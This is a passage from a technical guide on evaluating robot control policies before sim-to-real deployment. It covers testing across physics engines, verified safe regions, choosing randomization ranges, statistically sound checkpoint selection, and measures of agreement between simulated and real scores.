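The experiments show that policies from randomized simulators transferred while those from a single setting did not, but they do not relate the bound's value to real performance. EPOpt achieved this transfer without such a bound. To test the criterion, researchers could deploy the candidates from successive rounds and check whether those with lower bounds do better on the real machine. They would also have to allow for the computing time, since every round requires 21 training runs.

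### Running the policy in a second physics engine

Randomizing friction or mass changes a simulator's parameters but not its equations. A team can also test the policy in a different physics engine, the part of a simulator that computes motion and contact. The second engine may handle collisions, time steps and motors differently.

In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a humanoid robot to imitate 14 human motions. They trained separate policies in three simulators and tested each policy in all three and in a fourth, MuJoCo. A trial failed if the robot's body strayed on average more than half a metre from the intended motion.

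| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| IsaacSim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

All the policies were nearly perfect in the engine they had trained in, so more trials there would not have revealed a problem. The policies' ranking also depended on which second engine they were tested in, since the IsaacSim policies did better than the IsaacGym ones in Genesis but far worse in MuJoCo.

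Training in all three engines raised success in MuJoCo to 56%. On one motion, Lei and colleagues found that policies trained with randomized parameters in IsaacGym or IsaacSim alone succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo trials, while a policy trained in all three engines succeeded every time. They also report that policies trained in several engines with randomized parameters worked on a real humanoid. But they did not run single-engine policies on the robot, so the results do not show how well a MuJoCo score predicts real success.

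A policy can sometimes move between engines with little or no loss. In *∇Mimic* (2026), fully trained humanoid policies scored almost the same in two engines that used the same robot model and solver settings. Within one engine, however, turning on collisions between the robot's own body parts cut another policy's score from 0.87 to 0.75. A team should therefore check that both simulators model the robot the same way before it attributes a drop in score to differences in physics.

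Such checks can catch mistakes with little effort. *Around the World* (2026) describes a 270-gram four-legged robot whose lower legs weigh about a gram each. Running its policy in three engines exposed a fault in how one of them applied motor torques to such light parts, and the researchers changed the motor interface before deploying the policy. They also fed the same recorded joint readings into each simulator to confirm that the policy would receive identical inputs. In *SKooP* (2026), the fault was the training engine's default of zero for the rotating mass inside each motor. The policy failed in MuJoCo with that value but not with a realistic one, although it turned less accurately there than in the training engine.

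A policy can also fail in simulation because of an error in the physics engine. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a simulated robot puts a can in a basket. One policy failed in 23 of 90 trials. In 21 of those failures, the can shot away at high speed although the robot was not pushing it. The engine, PhysX, had wrongly detected an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the basket's thin wall, and had thrown the can out to remove the overlap. When the researchers replayed the same actions with a limit on how fast PhysX could separate objects, 18 of the 23 failed trials succeeded.

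They then placed the can in the basket in 300 positions, with no robot present. The can was ejected in 91% of them in PhysX and 5% in MuJoCo. MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and removes an overlap between objects over several time steps, while PhysX removes it in one. A difference in results between engines is therefore a reason to look at individual trials before retraining the policy.

A simulated success can depend on a quirk of the engine. *Physical AI* suggests replaying a sample of successful trials with a smaller time step, tighter tolerances or slightly different contact parameters, and rejecting behaviours that no longer succeed. This takes less work than setting up a second engine, but it doesn't change the engine's basic model of contact.

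Agreement between engines is weaker evidence when the engines are similar. *RFW-W* (2026) dropped 2,257 simulated objects in each of four engines and marked each result pass or fail. All four agreed on 81% of the objects. MuJoCo and Genesis agreed on 94%, the most of any pair, so testing a policy in both is a less independent check than testing it in two engines that agree less often. The four engines also used the same estimated masses and shapes. If a file shared by two simulators has the wrong mass for the invented arm's parts, both can produce the same wrong result.

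*UniLab* (2026) trains policies in each of two engines and tests every policy in both. It keeps the scoring rules from training so that a change in score comes from the simulator. *Booster Lab* (2026) tests humanoid policies in MuJoCo and then in a third engine, Webots, with the robot model and interface used for deployment. Its developers can use failures from either engine to adjust the randomization ranges and retrain, but that engine is then no longer an independent check because it has influenced the policy.

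### The size of a verified safe region

A team may want a single measure of how much variation a policy can handle, rather than a separate score for each setting tested. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) proposes using the size of the region of starting states in which simulated tests have found the policy safe.

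Their method begins with a small region around the target state. They derive it from a simplified linear model of the robot, for which they can prove a conventional controller is safe. They then train a neural network on starting states from this region and test it on new ones drawn at random. If any trial breaks a safety limit or scores below a required minimum, they add that case to the training set, retrain and restart the test.

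A policy passes when the test ends without a violation. Curcio and colleagues can then say with 99% confidence that at most 1% of trials from the region would break the rules. By the usual formula, this zero-failure bound requires 459 clean trials. After each pass, they stretch the region along one axis, for example to include larger starting angles, and repeat the test on a policy for the larger region. If they cannot find a policy that passes, they return that axis to its last successful length. The method ends when no axis can grow further.

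The final region was 6.14 times the size of the initial one for a cart-pole and 224 times for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. If these figures are volumes, as the method's stated objective suggests, they can't be compared directly, because volume growth depends on the number of state variables, which is four for the cart-pole and twelve for the quadrotor. The average stretch along each axis was $6.14^{1/4}\approx 1.57$ for the cart-pole and $224^{1/12}\approx 1.57$ for the quadrotor, or about 57% growth for both.

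The simulated tests did reveal weaknesses that the training curves didn't show. Curcio and colleagues also used domain randomization to train four reinforcement-learning policies for each machine, and the policies' average returns levelled off at similar values. In the enlarged regions, these policies broke safety limits in 7% to 20% of cart-pole trials and 15% to 54% of quadrotor trials.

The researchers compared the conventional controller with two verified policies on the real machines. One of the policies had trained with added noise in its observations and actions. In still air, this noise-trained policy settled the cart-pole in under 2 seconds from each of three starting positions, while the other policy took between 14 and 19 seconds. All three controllers had performed about equally well in the quadrotor manufacturer's simulator, but on the real quadrotor the noise-trained policy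 followed its route most accurately, and the conventional controller failed when a large fan blew on the drone.

Both verified policies had passed the simulated test on the same enlarged region, so region size doesn't explain why one settled the cart-pole about ten times faster than the other.

To test whether the size of the verified region matters, Curcio and colleagues compared policies from the first stage of training, when the region was small, with policies from the last. On the cart-pole, the first-stage policy trained without noise failed to keep the pole up, while the one trained with noise completed the task, though less steadily than its final version. On the quadrotor, neither first-stage policy finished the route, but that comparison took place in a simulator. The researchers conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer, but the noise-trained cart-pole policy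 completed the task with a small one. The final policies had also trained for longer and on more varied states, so their advantage may not come from the region itself.

Region size may still be a useful measure if someone tests it on many policies with regions of different sizes. The region also has a practical advantage, because it describes where the policy is safe to use. The invented team could verify its arm on the two higher friction levels, leave out the slippery one, and check each tray before use. But a 1% limit would allow up to 100 failures a month at the planned volume. The method can also take a lot of computation, as the quadrotor example needed 14 to 32 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores.

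### Choosing randomization ranges

All these tests depend on which settings a team includes. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey, notes that people still choose ranges largely by trial and error. Valassakis and colleagues describe a typical procedure. They first measured what they could, such as the size of objects, and guessed ranges for the rest. Then they ran a simple scripted motion several times on the real arm and in the randomized simulator, and adjusted the ranges until the simulated movements varied about as much as the real ones. Finally, they trained policies, tested them in the simulator and on the real arm, and changed the ranges again if necessary.

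Real trials used in the last step cannot also measure the policy's real performance. If the hypothetical team adjusts its friction range after watching the real arm fail, those trials have helped shape the policy, so the team needs new ones to test it.

A range that is too narrow leaves out conditions the robot will meet and makes the policy look more consistent than it is. If the invented team tested only the two higher friction levels, it would find a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 1.8, and it would not learn that the arm averages 62 on slippery trays.

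Training on too wide a range of simulator values can make the policy too cautious, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns, and some combinations of values may make the task impossible. Testing on too wide a range does not change the policy, but it can lower the average by including conditions that never occur. If no real tray is ever as slippery as the third level, the overall mean of 84 is too pessimistic.

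Matching the training range to the test conditions isn't enough to predict whether randomization will help either. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 18 simulated tasks with five widths of randomization. They then tested the policies close to the normal conditions and under shifted conditions that only the two widest ranges fully covered. Randomization could help all three learning algorithms, but its effect depended on the task, the algorithm, the width and the test conditions, so a team has to measure the effect on its own task.

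*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the real system first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. Linked quantities should vary together, so that a large part is not implausibly light. The team should then test the policy at the normal values and at settings kept out of training.

The team can start from manufacturing tolerances when setting ranges for some quantities, as sim2realai suggests, but has to guess for others. Muratore and colleagues varied the friction between ball and plate over a 40-fold range and the control delay from 0 to 60 milliseconds. Alternatively, the team can start with a small range and widen it as the policy improves. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand that manipulated a real Rubik's Cube.

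*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) explains why no range of simulator parameters can make up for an effect missing from the simulator. Any change to the parameters acts on the robot like extra torques at its joints, and the simulator's equations limit which patterns of torque these changes can produce.

Their solution is to add torques directly. At the start of each training trial, they give a small neural network random weights, and the network produces torques that depend on the robot's state, so the policy has to cope with a new pattern in every trial. In their experiments, policies trained this way were more robust than those from existing methods, both in simulation and on a 100-kilogram humanoid. Valassakis and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea, applying random forces that don't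 depend on the robot's state. These forces took a few hours to tune, compared with several days for the full set of parameters.

The invented team could also use such torques in its tests. A torque on the wrist that changes with the arm's position would act somewhat like a dragging cable, even though the simulator contains no cable. To decide how strong to make the torque, the team could move the real wrist slowly through its range and measure the resistance.

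## Choosing which saved version of a policy to deploy

When a training run levels off, many checkpoints have similar scores, and the team can deploy only one. If the team picks the checkpoint with the most consistent trials, its choice partly reflects luck in testing.

Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints, each of which fails in 20% of trials, and runs 10 trials of each. A given checkpoint gets through its trials without a failure with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

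$$1-\left(1-0.8^{10}\right)^{20}\approx 0.90$$

On average, about two checkpoints will have a clean record. Their scores have zero variance, so a consistency rule will choose one of them, even though that checkpoint fails as often as the other 19. The chance that at least one checkpoint has a clean record is lower if the team tests them all from the same ten starting states and they fail on the same ones. If their results matched completely, the chance would drop to 10.7%.

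Graded scores have the same problem. If 20 versions of the invented arm's policy all have a true standard deviation of 1.5, and the team runs 10 trials of each, the lowest measured standard deviation will typically be about 0.86, and the team might conclude that it has found a much steadier policy. If all 20 also have the same true average, the highest measured average will be about 0.9 points too high.

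When the checkpoints are equally good, choosing among them by luck does no harm unless the team treats the winner's test record as evidence that it is ready. If a single checkpoint completes ten trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 26%. If that checkpoint was selected as the best of 20, the team has to divide the 5% error allowance by 20, which raises the bound to 45%.

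Usually some of the winner's lead is real and some is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies language-model systems that repeatedly keep the best of several proposed changes, but its formula for the expected overstatement applies to checkpoints too:

$$\text{overstatement}=(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured averages, and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from true differences. The factor $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.87 for 20 candidates. Suppose the arm's 20 measured averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, and so a variance of 0.36. With 10 trials each, sampling error accounts for 1.5²/10 = 0.225 of that variance, so $h^2$ is 0.375. The winner will appear 1.12 points better than the average checkpoint, but 0.70 of those points are due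 to luck.

In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a study of improving the software around a language model, three versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 in the tests used to select them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when retested. In robotics, *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for handling cables, chose checkpoints by their success in the evaluation trials themselves and warns that its figures are therefore optimistic. For one type of policy, the best checkpoint succeeded in 24 of 64 trials and the runner-up in 23.

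### Fresh trials for the chosen checkpoint

The remedy is to run new trials of the chosen checkpoint and judge it only by those. A checkpoint that fails 20% of the time has a 96% chance of failing at least once in 14 new trials, which add little to the 200 already run for selection. But moving on to the runner-up each time a checkpoint fails weakens the evidence, just as repeating a zero-failure test until the policy passes would.

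New trials matter just as much after a staged search. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) narrowed 181 checkpoints to six finalists, then chose the winner by running each finalist 100 times on each of four tasks. The search used 7,980 trials, whereas testing every checkpoint fully would have taken 72,400. The reported scores come from the trials that picked the winner, so they may be slightly too high. Scores from another 400 trials of the winner alone would have avoided this possible bias.

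If new trials are too expensive, the team can statistically correct the selected checkpoint's score. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a method that adapts to the amount of selection bias and allows for any dependence between candidates, which suits checkpoints from a single training run.

New simulated trials reduce the effect of luck but not of the simulator's errors. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that when candidates' estimates have different biases, choosing the highest estimate also favors candidates whose performance is overestimated. For example, a checkpoint that has learned to exploit an error in how the simulator models contact may have the highest simulated average because that average overstates its real performance, and it would keep its lead however many new simulated trials were run.

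Neighbouring checkpoints can also differ more than a flat training curve suggests. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) applied many alternative training updates to each of their trained policies for simulated walking robots and measured the resulting returns. For a two-legged walker trained with PPO, the returns had a standard deviation of 799. A training method that discourages extreme outcomes reduced this to 196, but increased it from 265 to 413 on another task. Late checkpoints can therefore be worth comparing if a team can measure their differences reliably.

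### Ranking late checkpoints of a humanoid

Khor and Weng tested several ways of choosing among policies whose training had levelled off. They trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in two runs with different seeds, then scored selected checkpoints in a second simulator and on the real robot.

In the undisturbed test, 13 policies stepped in place. In the disturbed test, five policies crossed foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulated version of the disturbed test applied forces of up to 20 newtons to the ankles and feet instead of including these objects.

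The researchers compared each predicted ranking with the real one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. They scored the disturbed test with a performance reward, which covered posture, joint movement and staying upright, and a stability reward, which covered only the torso's tilt and rotation speed.

| Test | Predictor | Correlation with real ranking |
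|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, 13 policies | Training reward | Negative |
| Undisturbed, 13 policies | Ordinary simulation | Below 0.25 |
| Undisturbed, 13 policies | Adversarial simulation | Below 0.25 |
| Undisturbed, 13 policies | Worst-case estimate, best setting | 0.55 |
| Disturbed, 5 policies, performance reward | Simulation with forces | 1.0 |
| Disturbed, 5 policies, stability reward | Simulation with forces | −0.3 |
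| Disturbed, 5 policies, stability reward | Worst-case estimate, best setting | 0.9 |

In the adversarial simulation, the researchers trained a separate attacker for each policy to push on the robot's joints and limbs with limited force. The policies' ranking under attack matched their real-world ranking slightly less closely than their ranking in ordinary simulation did. One likely reason is that the attacks drove the simulated robot into movements the real one never made. Each policy also faced a different attacker, so its score depended partly on how well that attacker had learned.

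### How the worst-case estimate works

The worst-case estimate starts from an ordinary simulated test. Khor and Weng record how often each state $s$ occurs, $q(s)$, and the reward the robot receives there, $\psi(s)$. A program then looks for new frequencies $\rho(s)$ that make the average reward as low as possible without moving too far from the recorded ones:

$$\min_{\rho}\sum_s \rho(s)\,\psi(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s\frac{(\rho(s)-q(s))^2}{q(s)}\le k$$

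The new frequencies must also add up to 1, and none can be negative. When $k$ is zero, the result is the ordinary simulated average. A larger $k$ lets the program give more weight to states with low rewards. The researchers then rank the policies by these lowered averages.

This turns out to be close to a penalty on inconsistency. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, analyse worst cases of this kind, and their result implies that

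$$\text{worst-case average}=\mu-\sqrt{k}\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the recorded rewards. The formula is exact as long as it doesn't require a negative frequency. Otherwise, the worst case is milder. The ranking therefore resembles one based on the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, except that the deviation is between moments of walking instead of between whole trials.

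For pass/fail outcomes, the method cannot improve a ranking. It replaces a failure rate $p$ with $p+\sqrt{k\,p(1-p)}$, capped at 1. At $k=2.5$, 1% becomes 17% and 5% becomes 39%, so the policy that failed less often still ranks higher. Policies that fail more than about 29% of the time all tie at 100%.

### How much 13 and five policies can show

With 13 policies, a correlation of 0.55 has a p-value of about 0.05, meaning that a random ranking would give a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in twenty. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.85. This would be borderline evidence even if the researchers had fixed $k$ in advance, but they tried a range of values and reported the best one. With five unrelated settings, the chance that at least one would reach this level by luck is 23%. Neighbouring values of $k$ give related results, so the true chance is lower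 than for the same number of unrelated settings, but reporting only the best value still makes a lucky result more likely.

Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways, so a random order would match the real-world order exactly with probability 1/120, or 0.8%, and would reach a correlation of at least 0.9 about 4% of the time. A correlation of −0.3 is almost no evidence either way, because 68% of random orders are at least that far from zero. The perfect match, which came from plain simulation, is therefore the strongest single result in the study. But the same five policies gave −0.3 under a different reward, so a team should rank checkpoints by the reward that reflects what it needs from the robot.

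The worst-case estimates for the disturbed stability test were positive at every setting of $k$, which is some evidence for the method. A better test would choose $k$ on one group of policies and apply it unchanged to another. The second group would need about 30 policies to give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

### Does lower variance bring an estimate closer to reality?

Khor and Weng also offer a proof that the worst-case estimate ranks policies at least as accurately as the simulated average, however large the sim-to-real gap. They argue that reweighting lowers the variance of the rewards, that lower variance brings the estimate closer to real performance, and that closer estimates give better rankings.

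Reweighting can instead raise the variance. Suppose a policy fails 1% of the time in simulation, and reweighting raises this to 10%, which $k=0.82$ allows. The variance of the pass/fail outcomes rises from 0.0099 to 0.09, about ninefold. Reweighting moves weight towards bad outcomes, which are rare for a good policy, whereas the proof assumes it moves weight towards typical ones.

Even if the variance did fall, the estimate might not get closer to reality. The proof relies on an inequality of the form

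$$|\text{real average}-\text{estimate}|\le C\sqrt{\text{variance}}$$

and infers that the estimate with the lower variance has the smaller error. But the inequality only sets an upper limit on each error. If one error is at most 10 points and another is at most 5, the errors could still be 1 and 4. In the failure-rate example, if the policy fails 2% of the time on the real robot, the simulated estimate of 1% is off by one percentage point and the worst-case estimate of 10% is off by eight.

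The inequality cannot hold in general. A policy that scores 60 in every simulated trial has zero variance, so for any $C$ the inequality would require it to average exactly 60 on the real robot.

The method can also turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Suppose one policy scores 100 in 90% of cases and 70 in the rest, for an average of 97, while another always scores 90. If the real robot behaves exactly like the simulator, the simulated averages rank them correctly. But at $k=2.5$, the worst-case estimate for the better policy is about 83, below the other policy's 90.

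Khor and Weng acknowledge that reweighting does not necessarily bring the simulated distribution closer to the real one. The method may still be useful if a policy's weak moments show up more often in the real world than in the simulator, since a penalty on spread would then favour the right policies. The existing experiments are too small to show whether this happens.

### Scoring a dynamics model on recorded real data

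A team can use real-world evidence without running every candidate on the robot. *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba, 2020) describes doing this for a robot hand that turns a block to match a series of target orientations.

One team trained a second network, called a dynamics model, on the same simulated experience as the policy to predict how the robot hand and block would move after each action. They tested it on about 500 recordings from real robot hands, using the average negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the real movements. A low value suggests that the simulated experience resembled reality closely enough for the policy to have learned something useful. An earlier, weaker policy can supply the recordings, and the team can reuse them for every candidate.

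To check the measure, the researchers tested eight checkpoints from three training runs in 20 real trials each and counted the successful rotations per trial.

| Run | Days of training | Model's surprise | Average real rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 80.7 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 61.6 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 59.4 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 58.6 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 58.8 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 73.7 | 1.90 |
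| 3 | 5.2 | 59.0 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 63.0 | 2.55 |

Within each run, the checkpoints rank in the same order by surprise as by real performance. But the only statistically significant differences are between the earliest checkpoint of run 1 and the two later ones. The drop at the end of run 3, which the measure appeared to predict, has a p-value of 0.43 and could easily be due to chance. The results therefore support using the measure to reject undertrained policies, but provide little evidence about whether it can help choose between late ones.

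Zhang and colleagues also propose using surprise to decide when to stop training. In run 1, surprise had nearly levelled off by day 3.8, although the simulator's randomization kept widening. Another 1.6 days of training brought no clear improvement on the real hand.

The researchers also applied the measure to policies that had already run on real hands. Among five trained with the SAC algorithm, the one with the lowest surprise averaged 17.3 rotations, while the best averaged 30.7. The measure ranked three Rubik's cube policies correctly. Scores are comparable only between similar models, since policies trained with PPO had much lower surprise than SAC policies without consistently performing better. The measure also assesses what a policy could learn from its simulated experience, not what it did learn, so two late checkpoints with nearly the same experience can get similar values even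 if one has learned a bad behavior.

### Combining simulated scores with unfamiliar images

*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) presents VSDR, a method that combines a policy's score in simulation with a test of whether real camera images look unfamiliar to the policy.

The team first measures each policy's success in simulated scenes it did not train on. It then runs the policy in its training scenes, records the activity in one layer of its network, and fits a statistical model to that activity. To get a familiarity score, the team feeds recorded real images through the network and calculates how likely the resulting activity is under the model. Finally, it rescales both scores from 0 to 1 across the candidates and multiplies them. A policy with rescaled scores of 0.9 for simulated success and 0.2 for familiarity gets 0.18, while one with 0.7 on both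 gets 0.49.

Leibovich and colleagues trained 60 policies to pick up a small cube, using 20 kinds of visual randomization with three seeds each. They tested every policy in 49 real grasps and then repeated the whole test, which took about 130 robot hours. Success ranged from 0% to 92%. The rankings from the two rounds correlated at 0.93 to 0.98, depending on how the researchers scored a grasp, so noise in the real trials had little effect on the rankings.

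The researchers compared many versions of VSDR, with different network layers, statistical models and scoring rules. VSDR matched the real ranking better than the simulated score alone in 87% of cases, and better than the familiarity score alone in 86%. These cases all involved the same policies and real trials, so they are far from independent. Using 64 real images taken at the start of grasps worked about as well as using 704 from full demonstrations.

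VSDR helped most when the simulated test had no visual randomization, improving the correlation by 53% on average. The improvement was 8% with mild randomization and 5% with heavy randomization, so a team that already tests across widely varied simulated scenes can expect only a small gain. VSDR also ranked policies more accurately after the researchers removed similar ones from the comparison, which suggests that it would rank late checkpoints from one run poorly. Because it uses only images, it would not detect that the invented arm's tray is more slippery than the simulated one.

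### Newer methods and their blind spots

*How to Better Train VLAs* says that picking the checkpoint that will do best on a real robot "remains an open problem". One team in the competition it covers compared each checkpoint's predicted actions with the actions in human demonstrations kept out of training. This comparison helped the team detect overfitting, but it doesn't measure how mistakes build up once the policy controls the robot.

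Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, try to correct this weakness. Their method also compares predicted actions with recorded successful ones, but it tolerates deviations up to a limit. The limit depends on how much the actions in the recordings differ in similar situations, so it is tight when the robot is placing an object precisely and loose when it is moving through open space. Each step gets a score of 1 if the deviation is within the limit and a lower score if it is larger. The method multiplies these scores together as the recording goes on, then averages the running product:

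$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\prod_{u=1}^{t}p_u$$

where $p_u$ is the score at step $u$ and $T$ is the number of steps. Suppose a policy matches nine of ten steps and scores 0.2 on the other. A plain average gives 0.92 wherever the mistake occurs. The running product gives 0.28 if it occurs at step two and 0.84 if it occurs at step nine. An early mistake costs more because the real robot would probably no longer be in the situations that the rest of the recording shows.

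Kim and colleagues tested this on eight simulated two-armed tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. RACE ranked the best checkpoint first in 44% of runs and in the top five in 95%. The training loss on held-out demonstrations ranked it first in 31% and in the top five in 75%. With only eight tasks, the confidence intervals for these figures overlap. In 1,800 real trials with two types of policy, RACE's ranking agreed with real success more closely than the older measures did.

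These results came from settings tuned for each task. With the same settings for every simulated task, the average rank correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.69. The lower figure may be closer to what a team would get on a new task. RACE ranks checkpoints without estimating their success rates, and its developers say the chosen checkpoint still needs real-world trials.

Cowling (2026) found less encouraging results for action errors in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, which compared 82 checkpoints' errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 real trials. Models trained on more demonstrations had lower errors and succeeded more often. But among models trained on the same demonstrations with different seeds, the error did not predict which would succeed more often. With 200 training demonstrations, ranking the types of model by error nearly reversed their ranking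 by success, and the type with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials.

SmolVLA usually failed because the arm never started moving, which happened in 96% of its trials. Demonstrations cannot reveal this failure because the person controlling the arm always moves it. Among trials in which the arm did start moving, lower error on the demonstrations went with higher success, with a correlation of −0.81. Cowling advises against using such errors to choose between converged checkpoints, but had real-world results only for final checkpoints. The RACE experiments, in contrast, compared checkpoints within a run. RACE could miss the same failure, since it also relies on recordings of successful attempts.

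Both studies concern policies that imitate people. A policy that learned by trial and error in simulation may solve the task with different movements, and comparing it with human demonstrations would penalise it for that. It may be better to compare it with recordings of an earlier policy's successes on the real robot.

### Choosing among the arm's checkpoints

Suppose the team with the invented arm has 20 checkpoints saved after the training curve levelled off. It could run 1,000 new simulated trials of each, reducing the standard error of each average score to about 0.05 points. It would drop any checkpoint that collides, scores clearly lower than the others, or for which real camera images look unusually unfamiliar. It should not rank the rest by small differences in average simulated score, because the sim-to-real gap could easily vary more than that between checkpoints.

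Next, the team could run three finalists on the real arm under supervision, 30 times each from the same starting positions. If their real scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and vary independently, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Differences of less than 0.8 points could easily be chance, so if the finalists are that close, the team could take whichever is most convenient. It would do better to use its remaining real trials to measure that policy than to find out which of the three is best.

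## How well simulated scores predict real scores

A team can use simulated scores to narrow down its checkpoints only if policies that perform better on the real robot also tend to score higher in simulation. The team can test this by running several policies in both settings and comparing the scores. Each policy should start from the same positions and be judged by the same definition of success in both settings. Otherwise, a difference in scores may come from an easier layout or a looser definition of success.

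Kadian and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with their nine navigation policies. They scanned a real room with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into the simulator, so the robot could drive between the same points in both worlds. Each policy drove five routes, three times each, in three different arrangements of cardboard obstacles. That made 45 runs per policy in each world, and 810 runs in total.

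### Three measures of agreement

Suppose $n$ policies have measured averages $\hat S_1,\dots,\hat S_n$ in simulation and $\hat R_1,\dots,\hat R_n$ on the real robot. The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(\hat S_i-\bar S)(\hat R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat S_i-\bar S)^2\;\sum_i(\hat R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

where $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ are the means across policies. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation.

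Spearman's rank correlation, the measure Khor and Weng used for their humanoid checkpoints, considers only the order. If no scores are tied, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's rank in simulation and its rank in reality.

Rank correlation treats a mix-up between two nearly equal policies like a mix-up between a good one and a bad one. In 2024, Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to correct this. For each policy, they look at all the others that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real score. They then average these differences over the policies:

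$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\;|\hat R_i-\hat R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

An MMRV of 0 means that the simulator made no ranking mistakes, apart from any between policies with equal real scores.

As an example, four invented policies succeed in 20%, 40%, 45% and 65% of real trials. The table compares four simulators.

| Simulated success rates (%) | Pearson | Rank correlation | MMRV |
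|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 70, 75, 95 (all 30 points too high) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50, 75, 70, 95 (middle two swapped) | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.025 |
| 50, 70, 95, 75 (top two swapped) | 0.61 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 1, 2, 3, 90 (right order, uneven gaps) | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0 |

If the simulator swaps the middle two policies, each has a rank error of one, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6×2/(4×15) = 0.8. Their real success rates differ by 5 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 5 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.5 points, or 0.025. Swapping the top two gives the same rank correlation but an MMRV four times as high. A team that trusted this simulator would choose the second-best policy, whose real success rate is 20 points lower than the best one's.

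### Correlation and the level of performance

The simulator that overstates every success rate by 30 points gets a perfect result on all three measures. Adding 30 to every score also adds 30 to their mean, so the differences from the mean in Pearson's formula don't change, and neither does the order of the policies. A team that used this simulator to choose a policy would correctly pick the best one. But if the team required a 90% success rate, it would deploy a policy that succeeds in 95% of simulated trials and fails in 35% of real ones.

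Simulated scores can also be too low. On a dish-stacking task in *SimFoundry* (2026), which generates simulated scenes automatically, three policies succeeded in 100%, 100% and 40% of real trials but only 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated ones. The Pearson correlation was still 0.88, and the MMRV was 0. A team that required 90% success in this simulator would have rejected two policies that never failed in the real trials. In *DREAM*, where simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points too low, the correlations on two tasks were 0.98 and 0.99, again with an MMRV of 0. Both comparisons used only three policies, and a random ordering of three policies is correct one time in six.

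Bringing a simulator's scores closer to the real ones doesn't always improve its ranking of policies. Li and colleagues tested three policies on opening and closing drawers. When they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated scene, the average gap between simulated and real success fell from 27 to 20 points, but the ranking error (MMRV) stayed at 0.087. When they also matched the drawer's surface to the real one, the gap was 25 points, still below the original 27, but the MMRV rose to 0.142. Matching the robot arm's colours as well reduced the gap to 14 points and the MMRV to 0.050. A team should therefore report the gap for each policy alongside the correlation.

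### Policies trained in simulation

Kadian and colleagues trained all nine of their policies in simulation. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, mainly because nearly every policy succeeded close to 100% of the time in simulation. The correlation was 0.60 for a score that also rewards short paths, but 9 of the 36 pairs of policies still ranked in the opposite order in reality.

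The researchers then tried 22 simulator settings, combining wall sliding on or off with 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation to 0.84 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and reduced the number of reversed pairs to five. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers used the same policies and real runs to choose the setting and to measure the improvement. Turning off sliding made the simulator more realistic, but removing the noise did not, because real movements are noisy. The researchers suspect that their noise model was wrong.

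More recent evidence for policies trained at least partly in simulation is mixed. Simulated success was useful for predicting real success in Shi and colleagues' experiments, but ordinary simulation was poor at ranking Khor and Weng's late humanoid checkpoints.

### Policies trained on real data

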